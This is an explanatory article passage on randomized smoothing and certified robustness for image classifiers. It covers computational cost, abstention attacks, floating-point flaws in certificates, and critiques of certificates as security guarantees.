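According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 runs each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Adding a diffusion model makes every run slower. Carlini and colleagues denoised and classified 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU, so 100,000 runs took about two minutes per image, even though CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

Some methods replace most of the noisy runs with an estimate that takes less computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the radius in a single run. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a quick test, such as whether the network's top score in one noisy run is above a threshold. The threshold is set using a small collection of unlabeled images. The guarantee is that, on average over future images, the test will approve an attacker-changed prediction at most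 5% of the time.

This guarantee relies on the same Gaussian bound as ordinary smoothing. With σ = 0.5 and perturbations of up to 0.14, a false approval rate of 2.7% without an attack can rise to at most 5% under attack. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70% of predictions at this radius. The quicker test approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to find the label. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used full smoothing on the images it rejected, the share rose to 72%, with an average of 829 runs.

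An average guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each image. The average guarantee assumes that the original images resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose the original image may find images on which the test fails.

Networks with a tight bound on their sensitivity avoid the extra computation of sampling, but for now their certified accuracy is much lower than that of smoothed classifiers. The largest version of *LipNeXt*, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 in a single run, compared with about 60% for the best smoothed classifiers. On CIFAR-10, its best result at a radius of 0.42 was 55.8%, while FT-CADIS reached 68% at the larger radius of 0.5.

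### Forcing the system to abstain

An attack just inside the certified radius can make the vote so close that the system abstains, but this is less likely with more runs. For example, if the top label has a probability of 90% and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of size 0.6 can lower that probability to 53%. With 1,000 runs and a permitted error of 0.1%, the system needs about 55% of the votes to return a label, so it will usually abstain. With 10,000 runs it needs less than 52%, so it will almost always answer.

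More runs don't help if the system also requires a minimum certified radius. An attack of size r can reduce an image's radius by up to r. If a system accepts only predictions certified at 0.5 and has to keep answering under attacks of size 0.5, it needs a radius of 1.0 on the original image. In the ImageNet table above, the classifier with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. An attacker could therefore force it to abstain on images it would otherwise have labeled correctly, up to 12% of all images. Abstaining is usually better than a wrong answer, but someone has to deal with the rejected images.

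### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can make a certificate false. When a computer adds noise to a number a, the rounded sums that can occur depend on a. A program can often detect whether a value z came from a by subtracting a, adding it back and checking whether the result is exactly z.

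Voráček and Hein used this check as a classifier for a single brightness value. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the check, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. But 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so 0 got the other label even though it is 0.82 away from a, within the certified radius. They also built an image classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every one of these images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

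The developer is more likely to exploit this than someone who sends in altered images. If regulators demand certified robustness, a company could build such a classifier to pass the test, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognize emissions tests. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in the ordinary networks they tested, but they point out that this doesn't prove those certificates correct.

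Privacy researchers had encountered a similar problem in 2012, when Ilya Mironov showed that the last binary digits of Laplace noise, as computers normally generate it, can reveal the private value the noise is meant to hide. Developers of privacy software have since revised their noise mechanisms.

Voráček and Hein repair smoothing by rounding every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step. Their program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding noise and then rounding. In the example above, the repair reduces the certified radius to 0.6, which is correct. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it.

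The repair takes almost no extra time if all images share the same random noise. With new noise for each image, certifying an ImageNet picture took 129 seconds instead of 8.7. Sharing the noise is fine for measuring certified accuracy on a test set, but risky in a live service, because an attacker who learned the noise could design a perturbation to exploit it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar attacks on several kinds of certificate and a repair that uses interval arithmetic to track rounding error.

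### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to model security. Besides certified mistakes and mismatched norms, they worry about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its classifier is certified against attacks may neglect other precautions, and the certificate then becomes "security theater". They also say that certificates can help attackers, that researchers test on too few datasets, and that the available code is far from ready for practical use.

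Certificates can help attackers, but only to a limited extent. Someone who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip all smaller perturbations and search further away. This saves effort but doesn't make any attack within the radius succeed. Keeping certificates secret, as Cullen and colleagues recommend, does little against an attacker who has a copy of the network and can compute the radius.

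The worry about false confidence is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues give no example of anyone who relaxed their security because of a certificate. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that complacency could cancel the benefit. Whether it does depends on how organizations behave, which nobody seems to have studied for robustness certificates.

Cullen and colleagues' strongest argument is that certificates cover very little of what an attacker can do. A 2-norm certificate doesn't protect against a sticker, a rotated image, poisoned training data or theft of the model. But they go too far when they write that a certificate implies no inherent security. Certified accuracy is a proven minimum for the classifier's accuracy under small 2-norm perturbations, and adversarial training provides no comparable guarantee.

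There is little sign that smoothing is used in practice. In 2022, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reported no known deployed system with certified robustness. Cullen and colleagues still described the research as being at a low level of technological readiness in 2025, and in November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues called smoothing "often too expensive for deployment". None of the three papers names a system in use. The closest case is an experiment in *Denoised Smoothing*, which put a denoiser in front of online image recognition services and certified their predictions without access to the providers' networks. However, every noisy run is a separate request to the service.
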